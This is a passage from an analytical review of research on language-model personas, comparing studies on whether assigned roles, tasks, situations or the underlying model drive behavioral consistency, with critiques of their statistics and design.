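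The survival task also fits this explanation poorly. The differences were large there too, although its clear goal and need for cooperation might be expected to make it a fairly strong situation. Han and colleagues measured how far each agent moved from its original ranking by adding up the changes in rank. The partner's ranking, which is the exact reverse, is 12 points away, so 6 points is halfway. Agents high in agreeableness or openness moved about 6 or 7 points, and those low in these traits moved less than 3.

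A better explanation may be that a trait affects behavior only when the situation gives someone a chance to express it, which psychologists call trait activation. A refund dispute gives an agreeable buyer an obvious chance to be agreeable, but it gives an imaginative and curious buyer little chance to be either. In the negotiations, no buyers reached agreement, whether they were high or low on openness. In the survival task, 90 percent of the agents high on openness reached agreement, compared with 50 percent of those low on it. The same situation can therefore be strong for one trait and weak for another, and averaging over all five traits hides this difference.

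The ratings could also have missed real differences. Most buyers sound somewhat disagreeable when they argue about money, so a rater who goes by tone may give similar scores to a buyer who is about to give in and one who isn't.

As a third measure, Han and colleagues counted words that express positive emotion. Agreeable agents scored 10.3 or 10.4 in all four conversations, and disagreeable agents scored 4.6 or 4.7. The scores therefore depended on the prompt and hardly at all on the situation. This is hard to reconcile with the ratings of emotional tone, in which the negotiations were rated negative and the ice-breaking cheerful.

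The agreement rates are all multiples of 10 percent, which suggests around ten conversations per condition. A difference of 20 percentage points may therefore come from two conversations. The gap in concessions is large enough to take more seriously. To test situational strength properly, Han and colleagues would also need people outside the study to rate how obvious the right response is in each task.

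### Tasks that leave a persona nothing to do

Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, compared more kinds of role and task. They gave five models personas with an assigned mood (happy or sad), occupation, personality or political position. The models answered surveys, wrote essays and social media posts, replied to single questions, and held short conversations. GPT-4o then labeled what each text revealed about its author, such as whether they seemed happy or sad.

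The researchers measured consistency with entropy, a number that is 0 if every text gets the same label and 1 if the labels are evenly divided. With two possible labels, where p is the proportion of texts that get the first one, it is

H = −[p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)]

If nine out of ten texts by a "happy" persona seem happy, the entropy is .47. An entropy of .25 requires about 96 percent agreement, so the scale is quite strict.

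For the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, the average entropy was .07 for assigned moods, .23 for occupations, .27 for personalities and .40 for political positions. Surveys, essays and social media posts produced the most consistent results. In single questions and conversations, the models were not significantly more consistent about characteristics the prompt assigned than about ones it didn't mention.

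This seems to be the reverse of what psychologists expect of people, whose traits should show clearly in a weak situation such as a friendly chat. But some of the apparent inconsistency arises because the scoring treats neutral answers as inconsistent. One of the questions was about taste in music, and a conservative has no particular reason to sound conservative when talking about jazz. We wouldn't call a person inconsistent for keeping quiet about politics at dinner. As with the refund dispute, the task has to be one where the characteristic would affect the response.

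Low entropy can mislead in the other direction, because it doesn't require the persona to make any difference. When Llama 3.3 70B was assigned an occupation but no mood, its texts had an entropy of .05 on happiness, which was slightly more consistent than when it was assigned a mood. The texts were cheerful for every occupation, so their mood barely distinguished an economist from an artist. Reusens and colleagues measured how often a persona gets the same label, which is different from the cross-situational consistency that psychologists debated.

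They also found that assigning a role gives a model characteristics the prompt doesn't mention. Qwen 2.5, the model whose results they describe in most detail, played every occupation as extraverted except the economist. Its sad personas were less conscientious than its happy ones and more likely to seem like artists. So a company that assigns a model the role of economist may also make it introverted without intending to. This supports the suspicion that a job title partly describes a personality as well as a position.

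The models had more trouble staying in careless or antagonistic roles than in others, possibly because their developers had trained them to be helpful. These models are small or old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may stay in such roles more easily.

### Places and life events

*PTCBENCH* tested a more literal version of the person–situation question. It gave models a personality questionnaire that scores each trait out of 60, told them they were in one of six places (such as a bar or an office) and going through one of six life events (such as marriage or divorce), and gave them the questionnaire again. It assigned personalities to only one model, GPT-4o-mini, so that model's results allow a direct comparison of role and situation.

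| Trait | Score when high | Score when low | Gap | Change after "divorce" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 50.2 | 29.1 | 21.1 | −0.5 |
| Conscientiousness | 55.1 | 26.5 | 28.6 | −2.9 |
| Extraversion | 52.5 | 20.9 | 31.7 | −3.3 |
| Agreeableness | 51.1 | 25.7 | 25.4 | −0.7 |
| Neuroticism | 55.1 | 13.5 | 41.6 | +6.2 |

The last column gives the largest change among models with a high, medium or low level of that trait. Even so, the assigned personality changed every score at least six times as much as the imagined divorce did.

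This comparison has the same weakness as the 92 percent figure. The personality prompts set extreme levels of the same traits that the questionnaire measures, while the description of the divorce was not written to produce a particular score. The researchers could probably have narrowed the gap with milder personalities or a more distressing divorce. The table does show that a short description of a personality can easily outweigh a short description of an event.

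The divorce had a bigger effect when GPT-4o-mini had no assigned personality. Its extraversion fell by 10.3 points, about three times as much as in the table, and its neuroticism rose by 11.6. Assigning a model an explicit personality may make it react less to events, much as a red light reduces how much drivers' personalities affect what they do.

Some of the changes may have nothing to do with the places. In all six, the model's conscientiousness score fell by about 1.6 to 1.8 points when it had been assigned high conscientiousness and rose by about 1 point when it had been assigned low conscientiousness. An office and a bar ought to affect conscientiousness differently, so these uniform shifts look more like an effect of taking the test a second time, or of extreme scores drifting back toward the middle. Similarly, very neurotic versions of the model became 2.7 points less neurotic after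 the divorce, perhaps because they had started at 55 out of 60 and had little room to go up.

The second test's instructions also strongly hinted that the situation should affect the model's answers. They told the model to immerse itself in the situation and said that the place and event "might subtly influence" its thoughts. But the prompt included the model's earlier scores and some of its earlier answers, which may have encouraged it to repeat them. These results don't show which influence was larger.

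The researchers also compared the models' reactions to life events with human ones and concluded that the models often overreact by a factor of ten or more. In the most extreme case, Gemini 2.0 Flash became 18.5 standard deviations less extraverted after a divorce, compared with 0.02 in studies of people. But the two standard deviations measure different things. The human one is large because people differ a lot from one another. The model's is probably tiny, because a model gives nearly the same answers each time it is asked the same questions, and dividing by it makes even a modest change look enormous. Comparing the changes in questionnaire points would be fairer.

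GPT-4o-mini's conscientiousness score fell much further in some places when the model ran inside AutoGen, a program that organizes models into agents with their own instructions. When the score fell in a new place, it typically fell by about 2 points for the model on its own, but by nearly 20 in several places inside AutoGen. The weights were the same, so the difference must come from the surrounding software and the text it supplies. These are part of the model's situation too, so describing the situation only as "a bar" leaves out a good deal of it.

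### Repeating the same test

To tell whether a role or situation changed a model's answers, a researcher needs to know how much those answers vary when neither changes. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues measured this variation in 25 openly available models in *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. They gave each model the same personality questionnaires in 250 random orders. In most of the tests, the models always chose the most probable next word, which removes the usual random draw. The answers still changed, because each question followed a different series of earlier questions and answers.

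Larger models varied less, but even those with more than 400 billion weights had standard deviations above 0.3 on a five-point scale. Of the detailed personas, a Buddhist monk made the models' answers steadier, while a person with schizophrenia made them more variable. Having the models reason before answering generally increased the variation. Keeping the earlier questions in the input made the larger models steadier and the smaller ones much less steady.

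Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack the foundations for consistent behavior, whereas Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues describe their models as very stable. Their numbers are closer than their conclusions. In *Stable Personas*, the unexplained 6.8 percent of variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3 points on the 36-point scale, or 8 percent of its range. A standard deviation of 0.3 on a scale from 1 to 5 is 7.5 percent of the range. The measures aren't equivalent, because a score summed over 12 answers should be steadier than a single answer, but the disagreement is largely about what to compare the variation with. A standard deviation of 3 points is small compared with a 28-point gap between personas, but it would be large compared with a 2-point difference between models.

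Tosato and colleagues contrast the models with people, who they say have relatively stable views of themselves. But the evidence on people is mostly about rank order, and we can't judge how stable the models' rank order is from the standard deviation within one model unless we also know how much models differ. Suppose each model's answers vary around its own average with a standard deviation of 0.3, a variance of .09. If the models' averages have a standard deviation of 0.6, the expected correlation between two tests is .36 / (.36 + .09) = .80, and the variation within each model is a minor problem. If the averages have a standard deviation of only 0.2, the correlation is .04 / (.04 + .09) = .31, and the same variation is a serious problem.

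Averaging steadies models' scores as much as it steadies people's. Even in the second group, averages over two sets of 125 question orders would correlate .98 if the disturbances are independent. Fleeson found the same combination of unsteady single reports and steady averages in people. So the instability that Tosato and colleagues found doesn't by itself mean that models are less consistent than people, but it does make a single questionnaire in a single order a poor basis for describing a model.

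Human participants also had different experiences between reports, while the models received the same questions in a different order. It is reasonable to worry that so small a change has any visible effect. If question order can change a model's answers, then the effect of a situation such as a bar or a divorce is notable only if it is larger.

Reports of stability can also depend on which results researchers keep. *PTCBENCH* found stable personalities under neutral conditions, but its procedure required repeated tests to agree well and automatically reran those that didn't. This makes sense for a clean baseline, but it removes some of the instability that Tosato and colleagues set out to measure.

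### A design that separates role, task and model

The five studies overlap, but each leaves out something that the comparison with people needs.

| Study | Roles | Tasks or situations | Models | What the researchers scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Stable Personas* | Four levels of one characteristic | One topic, in short and long conversations | Seven | Questionnaires and ratings of text |
| Han and colleagues | High and low on five traits | Four conversations | Not compared | Ratings, word counts and decisions |
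| Reusens and colleagues | Four kinds of persona | Five kinds of writing | Five | Surveys and labels for text |
| *PTCBENCH* | Levels of five traits | Twelve places and events | One with assigned personalities | Questionnaires |
| Tosato and colleagues | Five personas | Question orders and wordings | 25 | Questionnaires |

Reusens and colleagues come closest to a full design, since every model took on every persona in every kind of writing, but they scored how the texts sounded. The concessions in Han and colleagues' negotiations are actions, at least within the game, and they showed a different pattern from the ratings.

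A full design would put every model in every role on every task and repeat each combination several times. For the company with fifty copies, the action could be how many of 20 items a copy sends back for more evidence. The tasks could be checking expense claims, supplier contracts and job applications, with the same number of faulty items in each. A short program can count the items, so no other model has to judge anyone's personality. The analysis would then divide each score into

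score = overall average + role + task + model + role × task + role × model + task × model + role × task × model + chance

The multiplication signs stand for interactions. Role × task, for example, is large if auditors are stricter than other roles on expenses but not on contracts. Researchers need the repetitions to separate the three-way interaction from chance. One condition should assign no role, so that they can see what each model does without one.

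The invented results below are averages over many repetitions for two models, two roles and two tasks.

| | Auditor, expenses | Auditor, contracts | Adviser, expenses | Adviser, contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 17 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| Model B | 15 | 9 | 7 | 5 |

The eight figures have an average of 10 and a variance of 15. Auditors average 13 and advisers 7, so roles account for a variance of 9, or 60 percent of the total. Tasks account for 27 percent. Models account for just under 7 percent, and so does the interaction between role and task, because moving from contracts to expenses adds six items for auditors but only two for advisers. Role therefore accounts for nine times as much of the variance as model does. But Model A sends back two more items than Model B in every column, so a manager who knew that could predict which model would be stricter in any of these jobs.

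To avoid another result like the 92 percent, the researchers could draw the prompts at random from those that companies use, and the tasks from the work that companies assign. They would also need to choose the models carefully, because several versions from one developer may behave so alike that the model's share comes out low.

The experiment wouldn't be prohibitively expensive. Testing eight models in six roles on six tasks, with ten repetitions of each combination, would take 2,880 runs, fewer than the 3,473 workday descriptions behind the 92 percent figure.

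## Whether an assigned role has its own pattern of response to situations

Most experiments on role prompts compare averages, such as how agreeable a model sounds with and without an instruction to be agreeable. An average can't show whether a role has an if-then profile like those of the children at Shoda, Mischel and Wright's summer camp. In the invented example below, one model checks 20 expense claims, 20 supplier contracts and 20 job applications. The table shows how many it sends back for more evidence.

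| | Expense claims | Contracts | Job applications | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 8 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| "You are a cautious accountant" | 15 | 11 | 4 | 10 |
| "You are a cautious recruiter" | 9 | 9 | 12 | 10 |

Both roles raise the average number of items sent back from 6 to 10. If "cautious" had the same effect in every task, each role would send back four more items than usual, which is 12 for expenses, 10 for contracts and 8 for job applications. Instead, the accountant sends back 3 more than that for expenses, 1 more for contracts and 4 fewer for job applications. The recruiter deviates by the same amounts in the opposite direction. A manager who knows only that both copies are cautious would badly misjudge the job applications, where the recruiter sends back three times as many as the accountant.

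To rule out chance, a researcher would run both roles again on fresh items and correlate the deviations in the first run with those in the second, as the camp researchers did with the two halves of their observations. None of the studies discussed here reports that correlation. Han and colleagues found that the same personality prompt affects some conversations much more than others, so role and situation can interact. Reproducing a particular person's pattern with a role prompt is harder, and Harry and Feng argue that a fixed prompt can't do it.

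### The argument against fixed personas

Suppose a city's emergency office tests a flood alert on simulated residents. A real resident may ignore a text from the city but leave at once when a neighbor knocks. In Harry and Feng's example, a simulated resident will ignore every alert if its persona includes "distrusts authorities" and obey every alert if it doesn't, so neither version has the real resident's pattern of response.

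To describe what is missing, they divide behavior as follows:

behavior = f(stable attributes, identity state, situation) + noise

The identity state is whichever of a person's identities, such as parent or employee, is active at the time. In a simulation, the language model serves as f. A fixed-persona system stores one description of each person and gives it to the model along with each situation. Harry and Feng's alternative, which they call person-in-context simulation, first selects an identity state and adds it to the model's input.

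Subtracting each person's average and each situation's average from the responses leaves the person-by-situation interaction. This can be split into a part that is typical of people of the same type and a part specific to the person. Suppose residents who distrust authorities are typically 1 point less willing to leave after a text alert than the two averages would predict. Jonas, who is one of these residents, is 1.5 points less willing. His type explains 1 point of this, and the other half point is specific to him, because the last alert he obeyed was a false alarm.

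The proof that a fixed persona can't capture that half point has four steps:

1. The output of a fixed-persona system depends only on the persona, the situation and random noise. The same is therefore true of the interaction in its output.
2. The first assumption is that whoever wrote the persona knew nothing about the person-specific part beyond what the person's type and demographics reveal.
3. The second assumption is that the situations in which researchers observe a person reveal nothing more about it either.
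4. Among people of one type, the simulated interaction then carries no information about the person-specific part. The person-specific part also averages zero within every type, so differences between types can't create a relationship.

It follows that

Cov(simulated interaction, person-specific part) = 0

Covariance is correlation before anyone standardizes the scales, so the correlation is zero too. (The proof also requires that researchers sample people independently, and that persona and situation are unrelated once the other quantities are known.)

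Step 1 is true of any computer program, and step 2 comes close to assuming the conclusion. Harry and Feng reply that the result is still informative because it shows that a larger model won't close the gap. They are right about that, since no model, however capable, can work out from "distrusts authorities" that Jonas once stood in a car park for two hours because of a false alarm.

Real personas may leak a little information, so they also give a bound for assumptions that hold only roughly:

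|Cov| ≤ 4M² √((ε₁ + ε₂) / 2)

M is the largest possible size of an interaction, and ε₁ and ε₂ measure how much the persona and the situation reveal about the person-specific part. On this measure, learning the result of one coin toss counts as .69. If ε₁ and ε₂ add up to .01 and M is 1 point, the bound is 4 × √.005 = .28. But the total interaction variance in Harry and Feng's Reddit data is .02 to .07, depending on the trait. If the simulated interactions vary about as much as the real ones, even a perfect match would have a covariance of .07 or less, well below the bound. The bound therefore rules out very little unless ε₁ and ε₂ are tiny.

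### What the proof leaves open

The theorem allows a fixed persona to behave very differently from one situation to another. The cautious accountant and the cautious recruiter are both fixed prompts, and their different profiles are consistent with it. The company's manager also has little reason to worry about the theorem, because the accountant copy isn't a simulation of any real accountant, so there is no person-specific part for it to miss.

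The result also need not apply to a persona written by someone who has watched the person in several situations. For example, the fixed text "Ignores the city's texts since a false alarm, but leaves when a neighbor asks" contains Jonas's if-then profile. Harry and Feng accept that such a persona breaks their first assumption, so their broader claim that richer personas can't correct the distortion is too strong. A record of what Jonas did in earlier floods might correct it, though a longer list of his hobbies wouldn't.

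Another difficulty is that their alternative seems to fall under the same theorem if we call everything stored about the person the persona. By their definition, a system with extra steps is still a fixed-persona system if those steps use only the stored persona and the situation. Their extra step uses the person's stored attributes, a stored set of possible states, and the situation to choose an identity state. The choice may be partly random, but the randomness carries no information about Jonas. An identity state could still help a model use what it has, but neither design can supply the false alarm unless somebody records it.

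### Simulated Reddit users

Harry and Feng tested both designs on Chameleon, a dataset of three posts from each of 1,667 Reddit users. Each user's posts come from three different subreddits, which are forums on topics such as relationships or personal finance. Every post has scores on 26 characteristics, including the Big Five traits.

The researchers wrote a persona for each user from the five most unusual of the other 21 scores, using sentences such as "This person seeks novelty, excitement, and new experiences." Claude Haiku 4.5 played that person and rated how it was coming across on the Big Five. In one version it received only the persona, and in another it also received the subreddit's name. In the person-in-context version, the prompt added an identity state such as "Quiet Withdrawn". The table shows the share of variance that lies between persons (the ICC).

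| Trait | Reddit users | Persona only | Persona and subreddit | Person-in-context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 1.9% | 95.4% | 86.1% | 2.3% |
| Agreeableness | 0.9% | 93.3% | 89.1% | 57.4% |
| Conscientiousness | 2.2% | 90.1% | 80.0% | 58.5% |
| Neuroticism | −0.7% | 82.8% | 59.6% | −24.8% |
| Openness | 2.0% | 93.0% | 84.6% | 48.9% |
| Average | 1.3% | 90.9% | 79.9% | 28.5% |

The 91 percent was almost inevitable because, with only the persona, the model received an identical prompt for all three of a user's posts, and only chance could make its answers differ. The 80 percent is a fairer test of whether a fixed persona responds to its situation, though a subreddit's name gives fairly little information about a situation.

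The 28.5 percent average can also mislead because it combines large positive shares with a negative one for neuroticism. A negative share means that one person's ratings differ more from each other than from other people's, which is far from the human result for neuroticism. Counting it as zero raises the average to 33 percent. Only extraversion was close to the human figure.

The researchers also measured simulated and real people differently. The users' scores come from what they wrote, whereas the model rated itself when it was only "about to write" a post. Self-ratings and text can lead to very different results, as in *Stable Personas*.

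For the person-specific part, the average correlation with the real users was .026 for the persona alone, .025 with the subreddit added, and .004 for the person-in-context version. The test could reliably detect only correlations of about .04 or more, so it can't distinguish the three. Harry and Feng suggest that the small positive correlations come from information leaking through the persona. That can't explain the .026, because a model that never learns which subreddit it is in can't respond to it in any person's characteristic way, whatever its persona says. Both the .026 and the .025 may instead come from subtracting each subreddit's average, since different users post in different subreddits.

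### What the human figure measures

Taken literally, an ICC of about .01 would mean that Reddit users have almost no lasting differences in personality. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, which Harry and Feng wrote with three colleagues, had reported an ICC of .26 from the same posts and scoring method. The difference may come from how the researchers calculated the earlier figure.

Suppose users don't differ at all, and each post's score varies by chance with a variance of 1. The average of three posts then has a variance of 1/3. If a researcher mistakes this for real variation between users, the ICC is

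(1/3) / (1/3 + 1) = .25

With a true ICC of .013, the same mistake gives .26. The paper describes its method as a one-way random effects model, which normally subtracts this chance variation. But its limitations section says that the variance of users' averages includes sampling error and that 26 percent is probably an upper bound, which suggests an uncorrected ratio. The analysis code would show whether the correction was made. Pure noise would give an uncorrected ratio of about .25 on every scale, so the similar ICCs on 26 very different scales don't rule out noise, contrary to the paper's argument.

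The corrected figure has a different problem, because it depends on how well the scores measure personality. To produce them, GPT-4o filled in questionnaires as if it had written the post, working from a summary of the post's language. One summary came from counting words in emotional and social dictionaries, and the other from a language model that picked out revealing phrases. On the average scale, scores from the two methods correlated just .06. (The human benchmark, in other words, is itself a language model playing people.)

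The paper puts more weight on a second figure, an average correlation of .71 between the two methods' profiles of a post across all 26 scales. But most people score much higher on kindness than on gambling, and the questionnaires don't all use the same rating scale. Two methods could therefore produce similar profiles without agreeing at all about which users are kinder than others.

If the two methods are equally good, a correlation of .06 means that only about 6 percent of the variance in either score reflects something they both measure. An ICC of .013 would then be about a fifth of that shared variance (.013 / .06 = .22), which is within the range Bauditz and colleagues cite for people's momentary states. This estimate is very rough, and stable quirks of writing style could make it wrong. Still, an ICC of 1 percent is compatible with ordinary personalities and very noisy scores.

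Some of the variation within users is probably real. Both methods scored posts in the personal finance subreddit higher on achievement and security than posts in a general one, as the researchers had predicted. But a simulation might match the 1 percent exactly only because it is as noisy as the scoring.

### Whether models are "state-blind"

*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* also concludes that language models are "state-blind", meaning that they would give a panicking student and a confident one nearly the same reply. But the prompts in its appendix begin "You are a person with the following characteristics" and tell the model to answer as that person. Since the profile describes the model's role, the experiment tests role prompting and not how models treat their users.

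GPT-4o and two smaller models answered 127 questions, such as whether to report a friend who cheated on an exam. They answered each one without a role and in six roles, including a distressed person and a driven one. Answers in a role differed from answers without one by about 21 percent on a measure of similarity in meaning, and this difference was nearly the same for every role. The paper infers that the models detected that they had a persona but barely distinguished one from another.

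Roles can all differ from the default character by the same amount and still differ from each other, so comparing the roles directly is more informative. Even the most similar pair of roles scored .83, compared with about .79 between a role and no role. The roles therefore differed from each other nearly as much as they differed from the default character. Each model answered each question only once per role, so it isn't clear how much of either difference is due to chance.

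### One sentence in an advertising test

Harry and Feng's other experiment gives the clearest picture of a role that only shifts an average. In an earlier survey, 829 Black American adults had each rated one of four advertisements for a clinical trial. The advertisements differed only in the headline, which promoted science, Black communities, lower blood pressure, or free groceries and cash. The researchers gave Claude Haiku 4.5 thousands of personas with similar demographics and one sentence about trust in medical institutions. The average ratings of appeal, from 1 to 5, were:

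| Persona's attitude | Science | Community | Blood pressure | Groceries or cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distrusts | 2.01 | 2.02 | 2.02 | 2.07 |
| Neutral | 3.09 | 3.16 | 3.08 | 3.45 |
| Trusts | 4.05 | 4.00 | 3.92 | 4.05 |

The attitude accounts for about 99 percent of the variance among these twelve averages, and the interaction between attitude and advertisement accounts for less than 1 percent. A distrustful persona rated every headline almost exactly 2. However, four headlines are a narrow sample of situations, and a wider sample might have revealed more of a distinct pattern of response for each persona.

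The real respondents showed a different pattern. Relative to the science advertisement, the blood-pressure advertisement did worse among people who trusted or distrusted the healthcare system than among neutral people. This held for both groups on appeal, willingness to take part and willingness to recommend the trial, giving six negative interactions. Only three were statistically significant, so the human pattern used as the target is itself uncertain.

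The personas reproduced the direction of five of the six. Harry and Feng then added one sentence that named the advertisement's theme, such as "This ad emphasizes contributing to scientific research." The advertisement already conveyed that theme, but with the sentence added, the personas matched none of the six.

This looks like a complete reversal, but much of it comes from a single cell. With the extra sentence, neutral personas rated the science advertisement's appeal 3.49 instead of 3.09. Both appeal interactions use that figure as their baseline:

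| | Trusting minus neutral: blood pressure | Trusting minus neutral: science | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the extra sentence | 3.95 − 3.17 = .78 | 4.10 − 3.49 = .61 | +.17 |
| With 3.09 put back | 3.95 − 3.17 = .78 | 4.10 − 3.09 = 1.01 | −.23 |

The six results aren't independent tests, and a small change in wording can flip several at once. The original score of five was also fragile. The same personas matched only two or three when the researchers compared the blood-pressure advertisement with the other three combined.

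The person-in-context version matched two of the six. It could hardly have done better, because its rule for activating a "Medical Skeptic" state depended on a persona's trust and not on the advertisement. Once the state was active, the model followed it closely. By chance, 479 personas answered both as skeptics and in another state, and they rated the advertisements 1.76 points less appealing as skeptics. The model can easily act out a state chosen for it, but Harry and Feng haven't yet found a reliable way to choose the state a real person would be in.

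### Building personas that change with the situation

Other researchers try to make the choice automatically. In *Beyond Static Personas*, researchers looked at 30 topics and found, for each one, neurons that were active more often when a prompt asked for a trait than when it asked for the opposite. Given a new question, their method identifies the most similar topics and strengthens the neurons found for those topics.

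A second model scored how clearly the answers expressed the assigned trait, out of 10. On two sets of questions, the new method averaged 9.59 and 9.26, compared with 9.43 and 9.10 for the best alternatives that needed no further training. Five human judges also ranked it first more often than any of the three methods they compared it with.

On these measures, a model scores higher when it expresses a trait strongly in every situation, and the researchers count lower variance as an improvement. A character who is lively at parties and silent at funerals would score worse than one who is lively at both, so the method uses information about the situation mainly to keep the trait constant. It didn't fully remove the effect of topic. Answers about history and nostalgia were still unusually calm, with neuroticism 1.6 standard deviations below the average topic.

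Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior*, come closer to Mischel and Shoda's theory. They divide each simulated decision into three separate calls to a model:

1. The model turns a participant's profile into five trait scores and a set of rules, without seeing the task. One rule might be that a risk of betrayal makes this person less cooperative.
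2. It reads those traits and rules along with the situation, and estimates the participant's current state, including trust and inner conflict.
3. It makes the decision from the state and the task alone.

The rules in the first call are a written if-then profile. Deng and colleagues tested the method on two sets of published experiments. One included a game in which players decide whether to cooperate, sometimes knowing what the other player chose and sometimes not. In the other, students reported how comfortable they and their peers were with drinking on campus. A score of 1 means the simulated group's results match the human results exactly.

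| Model | No participant description | Best alternative prompt | Three-step method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | .704 | .811 | .846 |
| Gemini-3-flash | .700 | .823 | .875 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | .714 | .770 | .869 |
| Qwen 3.5-max | .694 | .750 | .821 |

The method ranked first with all four models. Skipping the first step lowered the scores by .021 to .033, and skipping the second lowered them by .036 to .055, so each step seems to help. The method is still a fixed-persona system by Harry and Feng's definition, since every step works from the stored profile and the situation. Its success shows how much room their theorem leaves for such systems to improve.

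Deng and colleagues scored groups, and a group can match the human rate of cooperation even if the wrong individuals cooperate. Their method stores each participant's rules and reuses them on every trial, so they could check whether participants with different rules cooperate in different situations, and whether those differences recur when the trials are repeated.

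## Whether the underlying model has traits that persist across tasks and roles

Suppose the model is the individual, and its tasks and roles are the situations. Researchers have tested fairly thoroughly whether differences between models persist across tasks, but much less thoroughly whether they persist across roles.

### Psychology's consistency test on 80 models

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, studied records of AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps by running commands and reading the results. They collected 345,667 records from 21 public benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), dropped unsuitable ones, such as very short records, and limited how many could come from any one combination of model, task and software. The remaining 27,803 records cover 80 models and 12 types of task, including programming,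 research questions and dialogue.

The researchers described each record with 318 features. Of these, 211 concern actions, such as how much of the agent's work is planning. The other 107 concern language, such as how often the agent writes "we" or "please". A feature had to pass three filters to count as a possible trait:

- Stability within a task: the researchers randomly split each model's records on one type of task into two halves and averaged each half. The two sets of averages had to correlate at least .70, after a Spearman–Brown correction for the smaller number of records. This left 179 features.
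- Consistency across tasks: they made a table with models as rows and tasks as columns, and the columns had to correlate at least .30 on average. Of the 179 features, 118 passed.
- Differences between models: the ICC, with models as the individuals, had to be at least .10. This left 79 features.

The second filter tests whether a model's behavior is consistent across tasks, the same question Mischel and Epstein argued over for people. Zhao and colleagues set the minimum correlation at .30 because correlations in research on human personality rarely go higher. The share of an agent's actions that are planning had a correlation of .52 across tasks, well above that minimum, and an ICC of .24. Use of the word "we" was even more consistent, with a correlation of .71 and an ICC of .49.

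Many of the 79 features rise and fall together from model to model. Factor analysis, a method for finding such groups, reduced them to six factors:

| Factor | What an agent with a high score does | High scorers | Low scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | States what it will do next at almost every step | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K3 | GPT-5.1, o3 |
| Deliberate | Analyzes each result before acting | Kimi K2.7 Code, Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Nano |
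| Talkative | Writes full sentences and not terse notes | GPT-4o, the Llama 3 models | The GPT-5 Codex models |
| Responsible | Writes "we", "you", "please" and "thanks" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6, the Qwen 3.6 models |
| Energetic | Writes "Great" and "let me check" | DeepSeek V3.2 Exp, GLM 4.6 | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 |
| Absolutist | Writes "not", "never" and "always" | Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 | Most models are near the average |

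When the researchers repeated the analysis leaving out one type of task at a time, the first two factors were nearly the same in each run. The absolutist factor was the least stable.

The factors measure less than their names suggest. An agent that writes politely but deletes the wrong file would still get a high score for being responsible. Scores on that factor also correlate −.68 with a model's release date, so newer models tend to write less as if they were working alongside the reader. Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024 scores more than four standard deviations above average on it, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores more than one below. If these scores describe an individual, it is a single model version, not the whole Claude product line.

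### What the filters can and can't establish

The researchers kept only features with a correlation of at least .30 across tasks, so the high correlations for the 79 remaining features don't show how consistent models are in general. Of the 179 features that were stable within a task, 61 weren't consistent enough across tasks. Mischel and Peake found a similar gap in the Carleton students, who were much more consistent within one kind of behavior than across different kinds.

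The correlations that passed are still much higher than Mischel and Peake's .13, but Mischel and Peake correlated different behaviors with one another, while Zhao and colleagues correlated the same feature across two types of task. A closer human comparison is Newcomb's camp, where boys' extraversion in one situation correlated about .14 with their extraversion in another. For some models, Zhao and colleagues also averaged over many more observations than Newcomb could have collected on a boy in one situation.

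Language was more consistent than action. Of the 107 language features, 45 percent passed all three filters, compared with 15 percent of the 211 action features. People seem similar, since their expressive behavior tends to be more consistent than their goal-directed behavior. But part of the difference between language and action may come from measurement, because a program can count the word "we" exactly, while someone has to judge whether a step is planning.

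Another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, made those judgments. When a person labeled 56 of the same steps, the two agreed only modestly, with a kappa of .30 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa was lower for the labels that matter most for the planful and deliberate factors, at .22 for planning and .14 for reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B found planning in 22 of the steps and the person in 11.

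Averaging over thousands of steps removes random mistakes but not systematic ones. If GPT-OSS-120B tends to label the phrase "Next, I'll" as planning, an agent that often uses the phrase will look planful in every task, even if it plans no better than the others. So the planful factor could partly be another measure of style.

Zhao and colleagues also subtracted the average effects of the task and the surrounding software before they applied the filters. This makes the models easier to compare but raises their share of the variance. Suppose models differ in planning with a variance of 1, one model's records on the same task have a variance of 3, and tasks differ with a variance of 4. Models then account for 1 / (1 + 3 + 4), or 12.5 percent, of the total variance, but for 1 / (1 + 3), or 25 percent, once the task effects are removed. An ICC of .24 for planning therefore doesn't mean that the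 choice of model explains a quarter of the variation in how much agents plan. The second filter isn't affected, because subtracting each task's average leaves the correlation between two tasks unchanged.

For the company with fifty copies, the largest gap in the evidence is that the researchers didn't vary assigned roles. The agents worked under whatever instructions their software supplied. A model that plans a lot in 12 types of task may do so because of its weights, or because none of the 12 changes its default character. If the second explanation is right, assigning a role such as "You are an impulsive trader" might remove the difference between models.

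### What models report about themselves and what they do

If models described themselves accurately, a questionnaire could replace thousands of records. Zhao and colleagues compared their six factors with the models' answers to a Big Five questionnaire and found almost no relationship. Among the pairs that should match, the strongest correlation was .20, but in the opposite direction from expected. Models that described themselves as more agreeable scored lower on "we" and "please". Planfulness correlated .12 with conscientiousness, and the energetic factor correlated .07 with extraversion. In people, such correlations are usually about .30.

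The published significance levels imply that about 65 models entered this comparison. With that few models, the 95 percent interval around a correlation of .07 runs from about −.18 to .31, so that pair alone can't rule out the human figure. The four matched pairs together are stronger evidence of a difference, because all of them fall well short of the human figure. But the pairs are only loosely matched. Even a person who calls himself sociable might not write "Great, I can see the file" while repairing software.

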